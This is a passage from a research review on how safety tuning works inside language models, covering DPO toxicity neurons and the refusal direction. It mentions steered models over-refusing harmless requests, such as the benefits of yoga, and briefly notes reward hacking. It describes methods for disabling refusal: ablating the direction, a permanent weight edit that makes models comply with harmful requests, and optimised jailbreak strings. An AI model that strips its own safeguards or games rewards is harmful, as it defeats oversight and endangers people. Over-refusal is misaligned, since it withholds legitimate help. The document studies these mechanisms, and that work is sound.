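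The researchers began with the strongest directions in the change from base model to aligned model. They tuned the aligned model further, once on mathematics problems and once on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new change that lay along those directions. This made both the mathematics tuning and the harmful tuning more effective than keeping random directions did, though sometimes only slightly. With three quarters of the directions kept, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls. When the researchers instead removed these directions from a change that mixed harmful and mathematical training, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together.

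Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the weight changes with each other. The largest overlap was between harmful tuning and mathematics tuning or, in models tuned specifically for safety, between safety tuning and mathematics tuning. If safety had its own subspace, the changes from alignment and harmful tuning should share it, because they push safety in opposite directions. The researchers conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

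This conflicts with the 3% figure less than it seems to. Wei and colleagues also found heavy overlap, and they got their small share by excluding anything needed for general ability. Ponkshe and colleagues looked among the largest changes, but a part that serves only safety could exist outside them.

Their claim about activations goes further than their evidence. They found that harmful and harmless prompts produce activations in overlapping subspaces, and concluded that safety "is not linearly separable". But two groups can span the same subspace and still be linearly separable. If harmless prompts lie at (3, 1) and (3, −1) and harmful ones at (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), each group spans the whole plane, yet the sign of the first coordinate separates them perfectly. In Llama 2 chat, Wei and colleagues found that linear probes on more than half of the attention heads could distinguish harmful from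 harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. The evidence better supports the view that these models reserve no large region for safety, though a direction within the shared space can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Entanglement is weak evidence for reweighting. We would expect entanglement if safety tuning works through general-purpose features from pretraining, but a new feature that took its inputs from those features would be entangled with them too.

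### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning and preference tuning appear to leave most weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of published models before and after tuning, covering seven methods including DPO. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6–15% after supervised tuning. When the researchers repeated DPO training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost exactly the same model.

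A change that alters few weights can still have high rank. A change to every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters only 0.02% of the entries but has full rank, while a rank-one change can alter every entry. The changes that Mukherjee and colleagues measured were sparse but had more than 99% of the maximum rank.

Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Most models store their weights in a 16-bit format that can't record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. A weight of 0.01 therefore needs to move by about 0.00004, while a typical step in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that each training step computed a nonzero change for about 99% of weights, yet about 99% kept the same 16-bit value. Training software usually keeps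 a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps add up. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite a study in which training entirely in 32-bit numbers made the sparsity disappear.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted the unchanged weights again using a test suited to the 16-bit format. They found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after supervised tuning. Longer training changed more weights. Two models with very long runs, one of them over 3,000 steps on varied tasks, had 36% and 38% of their weights unchanged, compared with 45–54% for three others trained from the same starting point. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that the unchanged share falls as training continues.

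Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and training recipes. In a middle layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 (1 means identical sets), against roughly 0.43 expected by chance. Reinforcement learning also tended to change the strongest directions of the pretrained matrices little, while supervised tuning changed them more. Rounding does not explain which weights change, but pretraining seems to influence it, which fits the idea that tuning adjusts an existing structure.

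The changes are also more concentrated than their near-full rank suggests. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the largest piece of ΔW in each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the whole change, and added it to the base model. On reasoning tests, the resulting model scored about 99% as high as the fully trained one. That ratio includes what the base model could already do. If training raised a score from 50 to 80, a model that scored 79.2 would count as 99%, although it had recovered only 97% of the gain. Even so, one piece per matrix produced most of the improvement, and the thousands of small pieces that make the rank nearly full contributed little. Supervised tuning and distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, showed no such concentration.

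One reason may be that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information. Thinking Machines estimate that a run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits, if each attempt yields one bit for right or wrong. Rank-one LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about three million trainable parameters, and it matched full tuning in their experiments.

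In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1% by training only 13 numbers. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55.2%. The 13 numbers controlled fixed random mixtures of each matrix's own strongest directions, so training could only recombine what the matrices already did, which is about as close to pure reweighting as a weight change can get. But the model had already been instruction-tuned, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

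### Whether long training adds abilities

Researchers also study this question through outputs, by asking whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that its base model could not. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A base model with a 2% chance of solving a problem per attempt will usually fail on its first try, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128. If training raises the chance per attempt to 60%, the model looks far more capable, even though the base model could already produce the solution.

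Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's work on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

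*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a small Qwen model. After training, the model solved 29 problems that the base model had got wrong, but the base model also solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each. Longer training did add a modest gain in reasoning on top of a much larger improvement in formatting.

Ordinary reinforcement learning might be limited to what the base model can already do, because if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reward, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains. It proposes a curriculum as a remedy and argues that such training can take a model beyond its base. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites a study called ProRL, which argues that prolonged training can solve problems the base model failed on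 even with extensive sampling. The two long runs that changed the most weights in the recount by Zhu and colleagues came from the ProRL project.

A model may also have all the skills a problem needs without being able to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) discusses experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught a model new combinations of skills that it then used in new settings, and concludes that reweighting alone cannot explain every gain. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) describes an attempt by Zhang and colleagues to reconcile the two sides. In their account, training adds ability only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the tasks are difficult but within reach.

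There is good evidence that the short training runs of 2025 mostly made existing solutions more likely, but it does not rule out that longer or better-designed runs could do more. The evidence also bears only indirectly on safety, because the training in these studies rewarded correct answers to hard problems. A refusal is easy to write, and safety tuning mainly has to teach a model when to refuse.

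### What size and rank leave open

A low-rank weight change can add a new feature, so low rank alone cannot establish whether tuning reweighted existing features or built new ones. In an MLP, each key vector is one row of a weight matrix. Suppose tuning replaces one key so that it responds to a pattern that no unit in the base model detected. The network then has a new feature, but only one row of ΔW is non-zero, so the change has rank one and involves a few thousand numbers.

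A small change in the weights can have a large effect. Lee and colleagues found that DPO made GPT-2's output much less toxic while leaving its weights almost unchanged. The direction of a change can matter as much as its size. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the strongest direction of the weight change drifted much further in training runs where the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward than in normal runs.

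Studies that use LoRA restrict weight changes to a low rank from the start. They can show that a low-rank change is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that unrestricted tuning would also have produced a low-rank change. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that unrestricted safety tuning of reasoning models changed most layers with a high stable rank, so the concentration that Cai and colleagues found in reinforcement learning for reasoning does not extend to all safety tuning.

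A low-rank weight change also does not necessarily shift activations along a single direction, such as the one that researchers have linked to refusal. A model with 32 layers has 64 matrices that write to the residual stream, two per layer. If each receives a rank-one change with its own u, together they can push activations along 64 different directions. Abu Shairah and colleagues got a single direction only because they used the same ŝ everywhere. Conversely, a full-rank change may shift activations mainly along one direction for the inputs that matter. Researchers have to run the model and look at its activations to find out which has happened.

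## Neuron-by-neuron comparisons of how preference tuning reduces toxic text

Lee and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 medium that produce toxic text, used DPO to make the model produce less of it, and then checked what had happened to those parts by comparing activations before and after tuning. In this work, a neuron is one key-value pair of an MLP, and its activation is f(x·k), which scales its value vector. Other researchers have since repeated the analysis on larger models, and Lee helped correct one of its main claims.

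### Finding the toxic neurons

The team first trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The probe used the last layer's residual stream, averaged over each comment, and classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. A classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic might do almost as well, because about 90% of the comments are non-toxic in the version of this dataset that Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used for *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*.

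The probe is a direction, w, so Lee and colleagues could compare it with every value vector in the model. They kept the 128 most similar. To rank the tokens that a value vector makes more likely, they took its dot product with each token's embedding. One vector in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Another, in layer 12, promotes "delusional", "arrogant" and "nonsense".

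They then tested whether these directions cause toxic text, using 1,199 prompts known to draw extremely toxic continuations from language models. GPT-2's continuations had an average toxicity of 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting a multiple of w from the last layer lowered this to 0.245, and subtracting the layer-19 value vector instead lowered it to 0.305. So the base model already had directions that control toxicity.

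The researchers used Wikipedia sentences as prompts for the DPO training. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's normal output. To generate the rejected one, they ran GPT-2 with an algorithm that used the probe to push its activations towards toxicity. They made 24,576 pairs, although training converged after about 6,000. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

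The rejected continuations were generated with the help of the probe, so they were toxic in exactly the sense that the probe measures. It is therefore not very surprising that tuning had effects along the probe's direction. Several later studies used the same preference pairs, so they share this weakness.

### An offset away from the toxic keys

After DPO, every part of the model, including the toxic keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. A similarity of 0.99 still allows a vector to move sideways by about 14% of its length, but the average change was far smaller. Yet the toxic neurons were much less active on the test prompts. Since their keys had hardly changed, the drop in activity must have come from a change in the residual stream.

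Let δ be the difference between the residual stream after tuning and before it, at the point where a toxic neuron reads it. The neuron's new match is

(x + δ)·k = x·k + δ·k

Suppose an insulting prompt used to give a match of 2.0 and δ·k is −2.5, so the match is now −0.5. For f, GPT-2 uses GELU, which passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. The activation therefore falls from about 1.95 to about −0.15, while the value vector does not change.

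The effect on the output is large. If the value vector has a dot product of 1.5 with an insult's embedding, the neuron multiplied the insult's weight among the possible next tokens by exp(1.95 × 1.5), or about 19, before tuning and by exp(−0.15 × 1.5), or about 0.8, afterward.

Lee and colleagues traced the offset δ to small changes in the value vectors of earlier layers. To their surprise, most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to δ. This is because most neurons are inactive on any given input, and under GELU an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation, which flips the direction of whatever it adds. The change to each weight can be tiny because the effects add up across neurons. For example, 50,000 inactive neurons in earlier layers might each have an activation of −0.1. If tuning moves each of their value vectors by 0.0005 along a toxic key of length one, each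 neuron lowers the match with that key by 0.00005, and together they lower it by 2.5.

Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO spreads small changes across the model because it penalizes drift from the reference model. Ordinary supervised tuning has no such penalty, which might also explain why Jain, Kirk and colleagues found wrappers in late layers instead. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, the tuned model's toxicity went back up to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's toxic abilities rather than removed them.

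### How much the toxic neurons explain

These experiments showed that the toxic neurons can produce toxic text and that their activations fell after tuning, but not how much of the fall in toxicity came from those neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *Beyond Toxic Neurons*. Lee joined them for the 2025 revision, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, which covers GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They used the same training pairs and test prompts but a different toxicity classifier, which gave the untuned GPT-2 a score of 0.545.

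In each untuned model, Yang and colleagues picked the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the toxicity probe, set each neuron's activation to its average in the tuned model, and left the rest of the network unchanged. If DPO works by quietening toxic neurons, the patched model should produce about as little toxic text as the tuned one. In GPT-2, patching lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210, so these neurons account for 24% of the effect. The share was 16.5% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

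The researchers also tried a stricter definition, under which a neuron is toxic only if at least one of the ten tokens it promotes most is toxic. Only 59 neurons in GPT-2 and three in Gemma qualified. The qualifying neurons explained 20% of the effect in GPT-2 and less than 2% in each of the other models.

The toxic neurons account for under a third of the effect by every one of these measures, but the exact share depends on the method. An early version of the work, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, put it at 31.8% after ablating the most toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues later put it at 4.9% by adding up how far each neuron had moved the residual stream along the probe's direction. Model size may partly explain the low figures, since a fixed set of 256 neurons is about 0.26% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium but only 0.06% in Llama. It can't be the whole reason, because 256 neurons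 are a larger share of Gemma than of Llama and still explained less of the effect.

### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron pushes the residual stream towards toxicity. For a neuron with activation m and value vector v, this contribution is

c = m (v·w) / ‖w‖²

where w is again the probe's direction. After DPO, the contribution fell in 58% of GPT-2's neurons and in 52–53% of the neurons in the larger models. In the others it rose. The overall reduction is what remains after most of these changes cancel. If 53 neurons in every hundred lower toxicity by one unit and 47 raise it by one unit, the net fall is only six units.

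Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons with reduced contributions into four groups, based on whether the value vector points towards toxicity or away from it and whether the activation is positive or negative. The examples below use invented activations and set (v·w)/‖w‖² to 1 or −1.

| Value vector | Activation before and after | Contribution before and after | Share of the group in GPT-2 | Share in Llama |
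|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 7% | 25% |
| Toxic | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.10 → −0.12 | 39% | 24% |
| Anti-toxic | 0.50 → 0.55 | −0.50 → −0.55 | 3% | 25% |
| Anti-toxic | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 51% | 26% |

Lee and colleagues had looked only at neurons of the first kind. In GPT-2, more than half of the neurons that helped reduce toxicity were anti-toxic neurons with negative activations. A negative activation reverses the neuron's value vector, so the neuron adds a little toxicity. DPO reduces this effect by moving the activation closer to zero.

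When the researchers patched all four groups into the untuned models, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as far in Llama and Gemma. These results are less surprising given the method. The value vectors hardly change, so a neuron can lower its contribution only if its activation moves in the direction the table shows, which means the four patterns follow from how the groups were defined. The patch also leaves out every neuron that pushed towards more toxicity, so we should expect it to overshoot, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

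A more informative check patched in only the excluded neurons, whose contributions had risen. This made all four models more toxic, and raised GPT-2's toxicity from 0.545 to 0.853. The contributions therefore track a real effect on the output, but they do not simply add up. In Mistral, patching the first group, about 71,000 neurons, lowered toxicity by only 0.005, while patching the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it by 0.052. Percentages like "24% of the effect" are best read as the result of one particular intervention, not as shares of a fixed total.

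Yang and colleagues also found no correlation between how toxic a neuron's value vector was and how its activation shifted, and called the shifts "largely random". Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. They found that DPO's changes were small and diffuse, but largest in the neurons most strongly aligned with toxicity or against it. Both results can be right, because they measured the size of each change and ignored its sign. The most toxic neurons could change more than others, with some increasing and others decreasing. A tendency too weak to detect in single neurons can still have a clear effect when added up over hundreds of thousands of them.

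### Reproducing the effect without tuning

Yang and colleagues then tried to get the same result without using anything from the tuned models. They took the 55% of neurons that ranked highest for similarity to the probe within their groups and changed each activation by 1%, lowering it if the neuron's value vector was toxic and raising it if the vector was anti-toxic. For example, an activation of 0.500 on a toxic vector became 0.495, and one of −0.100 became −0.101. Such small changes are enough because each edit lowers the neuron's contribution by 1% of its size, so none of the edits cancel each other.

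| Model | Untuned | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | Activations edited by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

The edited models produced no more toxic text than the tuned ones. However, when the models continued sentences from Wikipedia, a score for how many words matched the real text fell by 5–13% after the edits, while DPO barely affected it. The method worked almost as well without a probe, when the researchers replaced w with the difference between the average embeddings of five swear words and of five friendly words such as "thanks" and "welcome".

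This is good evidence that reweighting is enough to produce DPO's effect on toxicity. The edits used only neurons and a direction that already existed in the base model. But they do not show that DPO works the same way, because all the edits push in one direction, whereas nearly half of the changes under DPO push in the opposite direction.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result for safety more broadly in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*. They tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO to give less harmful answers, using a method that can only multiply each activation by a learned factor. The models became safer, so rescaling existing neurons was enough too. The researchers then patched the 20,000 neurons that had changed most, between 3% and 6% of the total, into the models as they were before DPO. This recovered over 90% of the tuned models'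 safety on the main test, although on a harder test the Llama 2 model recovered only about 80% of the safety that DPO had added.

Five per cent is far less than the half of all neurons that Yang and colleagues described, but the two studies selected neurons differently. Chen and colleagues chose the neurons that changed most, regardless of their function. These neurons promoted tokens unrelated to safety, including food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets. The effects of tuning may therefore be fairly concentrated, but not in the neurons that promote toxic words.

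The most striking evidence that DPO reuses pretrained features comes from tests in other languages. Li and colleagues trained multilingual models on the same 24,576 English pairs and tested them in 17 languages. For one model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Because the tuning data was all in English, whatever carried the effect to other languages must have come from pretraining. Li and colleagues identified 36 toxic neurons that were active in this model and found that the neurons' activations fell in every language after tuning. Some of these neurons promoted related words in several languages. Toxicity fell most in the languages whose sentences the model represented most like their English translations.

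Li and colleagues conclude that DPO transfers between languages because it suppresses these neurons. They showed that lowering the 36 activations by hand reduces toxicity in all 17 languages. Like Lee and colleagues' evidence for GPT-2, this shows that the neurons can control toxicity, but it doesn't show that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by suppressing them.

### Whether this is still a bypass

The claim that DPO does not remove the model's toxic abilities has held up well. In all four models that Yang and colleagues studied, the value vectors were almost identical before and after tuning. Later work has undermined the claim that DPO works by switching off a few neurons, and this explanation fits the larger models worst.

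The change still counts as a bypass only if ordinary inputs stop triggering the old mechanism, as in the worked example where the match fell from 2.0 to −0.5. Suppose instead that a toxic neuron still pushes towards an insult with a strength of 2, while small shifts in thousands of other neurons push against it with a combined strength of 3. The insult doesn't appear, but the input triggers the mechanism as strongly as before. This is still reweighting, but it is better described as a counterweight than as a bypass.

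The two accounts make different predictions. If DPO mainly adds an offset that keeps the residual stream away from toxic keys, cancelling the offset should bring the toxicity back. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested something close to this. They calculated the average difference between the tuned and untuned models' activations on toxic text at each layer, and removed that direction from the tuned model's activations as it ran. In GPT-2 medium, toxicity rose from 0.224 to 0.315, about a third of the way back to the untuned 0.513. In the original Gemma 2B, it rose only from 0.244 to 0.248, compared with 0.486 in the untuned model.

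A single average offset explains part of the effect in GPT-2 and almost none of it in Gemma, much as the patching results would suggest. The test isn't decisive, because subtracting the average wouldn't eliminate an offset that varied from prompt to prompt. Still, "bypass" seems a fair description of part of what DPO does in GPT-2, but a poor one of what it does in the larger models.

Because the changes are spread thinly over many neurons, Yang and colleagues infer that harmful abilities are "thinly masked" and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could expose them. The evidence for this is mixed. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also searched for prefixes that would make the tuned model's activations resemble the untuned model's. The best prefixes raised GPT-2 medium's toxicity to 0.660, higher than before tuning, but raised Gemma's only to 0.269. A change spread over many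 neurons might be harder to undo than one that depends on a few, because it has no single point of failure. These results may be specific to DPO, since *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports that other preference-tuning methods alter a model's internals differently.

### Toxic wording and moral conduct

The training pairs contrasted plain continuations of Wikipedia sentences with vulgar ones. They didn't require the model to consider whether a statement was true or whom it might hurt. One of Lee and colleagues' test prompts was "So I'm starting to think she's full of". The untuned model completed it with a swear word, and the tuned model with "it". The accusation against the woman is the same in both versions, but the tuned model's wording is more polite.

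The scoring tools can also miss harmful text. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) tested five classifiers, including Perspective API, on harmful replies that contained no openly toxic language. The classifiers missed so many that the researchers had to rely on human judges. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that methods for reducing toxicity can also suppress dialect and legitimate ways of talking about identity. A model can therefore improve its toxicity score by avoiding harmless language.

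Lee and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues all measured toxicity with Perspective API, which Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bye Bye Perspective API* as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat these measurements exactly.

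These results also may not extend to other kinds of safety. Chen and colleagues point out that if broad safety tuning worked simply by avoiding toxic words, the most important neurons should promote such words. In their models, those neurons did not. Li and colleagues note that English tuning against toxic language carried over well to other languages, while earlier studies found that English tuning to refuse malicious requests carried over poorly, even to Chinese. If both kinds of tuning relied on the same features, we would expect them to transfer about equally well. A model probably has to recognise different things to refuse a request and to avoid a swear word.

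## Interventions on the refusal direction

A chat model's toxicity varies by degree, but the model either answers or declines most requests. In many models, one direction in the residual stream seems to control this choice. Researchers test this by ablating that direction and steering along it.

### Switching refusal off and on

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the models had learned to refuse through preference tuning and others through supervised tuning. For each model, the researchers took its average activation on 128 harmful requests and subtracted its average on 128 harmless ones:

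r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This vector, r, is called the difference in means. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and that harmful requests average (4, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). Then r = (3, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. Removing this direction from a harmful request at (3.8, 2) gives (0, 2). Adding r to a harmless request at (1.2, 2) gives (4.2, 2), which looks like a harmful request.

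A real model gives a different r at each depth, so the researchers picked the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects, then tested it on new requests. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. For example, one Llama 3 model wrote a defamatory article about a president's supposed heroin addiction, which it had previously declined to write. Adding the direction made the models refuse more often on 100 harmless requests. A Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applied the same two tests to newer Llama and Qwen models to check directions it used for another purpose.

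The removal can also be made permanent by editing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

Here r̂ is r scaled to length one. After this edit, the three larger Qwen models complied with 78–84% of 159 harmful requests from a standard test. The Llama 2 models complied less often when given their default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines. The 70-billion-parameter version complied with 4.4% of the requests with that prompt and 62.9% without it. So removing one direction did not always disable refusal, even in the original study.

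The edit had little effect on most other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores for general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that this test covers conspiracies and stereotypes, on which a chat model might normally refuse to go along with the question.

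"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" also examines what happens to the direction when a prompt alone defeats refusal. In a small Qwen model, adding a string of characters optimised as a jailbreak to the end of harmful requests reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests. Random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the jailbreak string. The test covered only one such string in one model, but it suggests that the direction matters in ordinary processing and not only when researchers intervene.

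None of these tests shows what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it the "refusal direction" for what it does, and they acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

### Cones of refusal directions

The difference in means is computed from two sets of prompts, so it may not be the best direction for controlling refusal, or the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead used optimisation to find directions that cause refusal when added and stop it when removed, without changing answers to harmless requests. These directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means or better, and had smaller side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference in means lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it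 only to 56.7. Part of the loss of truthfulness therefore came from using an imprecise direction.

The researchers then searched for regions of directions that work. They found cones, each containing every combination of a few perpendicular directions with non-negative weights. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the directions worked poorly in cones with more dimensions.

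Suppose, for example, that a harmful request has a strength of 1 along each of two perpendicular directions, and the model refuses when the two strengths add up to more than 1.5. The request scores 2, so the model refuses. Removing either direction leaves a score of 1, removing the diagonal between them leaves 0, and removing any other direction between the two leaves a score between 0 and 1, so the model complies in every case. Adding any of these directions at a strength of 2 to a request that scores 0 makes the model refuse. Infinitely many directions would therefore pass both of Arditi and colleagues' tests, even though the model decides whether to refuse based on a single sum.

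A cone is therefore weak evidence that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues recognised the related problem that perpendicular directions can affect each other, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. When they removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, activations in later layers also became less similar to the difference in means. They therefore introduced a stricter test, under which two directions are independent only if removing either one does not change the activations' similarity to the other at any layer.

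Several directions passed this test and still stopped refusals more often than random directions did, though each additional one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Text strings optimised to weaken one of these directions also got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did.

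These results make it likely that several separate signals contribute to refusal. They don't show that the model makes several separate decisions, because the two directions in the example above are also independent but feed into one sum. The researchers also optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they acknowledge may have limited how distinct the mechanisms they found were.

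### Recognising harm and refusing

A direction could cause refusal by making the rest of the network represent a request as harmful, or by making the model start its answer with "Sorry". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found both kinds of direction in chat models.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the end of the full prompt, after the markers that a chat program adds. They had noticed that models refuse less often without those markers, which suggested that refusal forms there. The most useful cases were the models' mistakes, when they answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When a model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the full prompt they resembled those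 for harmless requests it had answered. The model complied even though its activations had contained information about harm.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request. In Llama 2, they found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only around 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request made the model refuse, so a test that only counts refusals cannot distinguish the two.

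To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Normally it answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When the request was to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

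The harmfulness direction therefore does more than promote certain words, because it leads to a refusal in one setting and to "Certainly" in the other. The refusal direction looks shallower. Adding it to the question about the bomb also produced "No", which there means the request is harmless. A reader of the researchers' blog post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may only trigger words associated with refusing, and that whether models represent the idea of declining is an open question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of refusal, where a small Qwen model declines because it doesn't know the answer. The direction it found mainly promoted the opening words of a refusal.

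Later work supports the separation. *HARC* (2026) found it in five model families, though how far the two directions diverge depends on the layer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which recognising a harmful request and refusing it happened in different layers.

Separating the harm signal from the refusal signal also helps explain jailbreaks, some of which weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harm signal in place. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a detector, which correctly classified 75% of prompts that had used persuasion to get past a Qwen2 model's refusals. Llama Guard 3, a separate model tuned to detect unsafe content, correctly classified 17.8%.

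This arrangement would fit the reweighting account well, since tuning would only have to strengthen the link from the harm signal to refusal. But Zhao and colleagues studied chat models, not base models, so they did not show that the harm signal existed before the link.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests that are not dangerous, such as transcribing a recording they cannot hear. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, ask for something the model cannot do, or treat it as human. The last covers harmless requests that sound dangerous, which models sometimes refuse by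 mistake.

The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each category. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for crime and hate speech were close, at 0.92, while the general safety direction and the one for incomplete requests were almost perpendicular, at 0.13. Sampling error cannot explain the low similarities, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had similarities above 0.95.

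A more serious concern, raised in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, is that a difference in means can reflect the topics of the prompts. Joad and colleagues checked for this and found that every category covered many topics. They also rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, then recomputed the directions. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, steering produced refusals that cited such limits in 26 of 50 cases, up from 6. Topic probably isn't the main explanation, but the check doesn't rule it out, because two of the six kinds of rewriting had no such effect.

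Although the directions differed, adding them had much the same effect. The researchers used 100 test prompts that called for a refusal and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that each model refused half of each group without steering. With strong steering along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The other models behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had only a modest effect in Llama and essentially none in Qwen.

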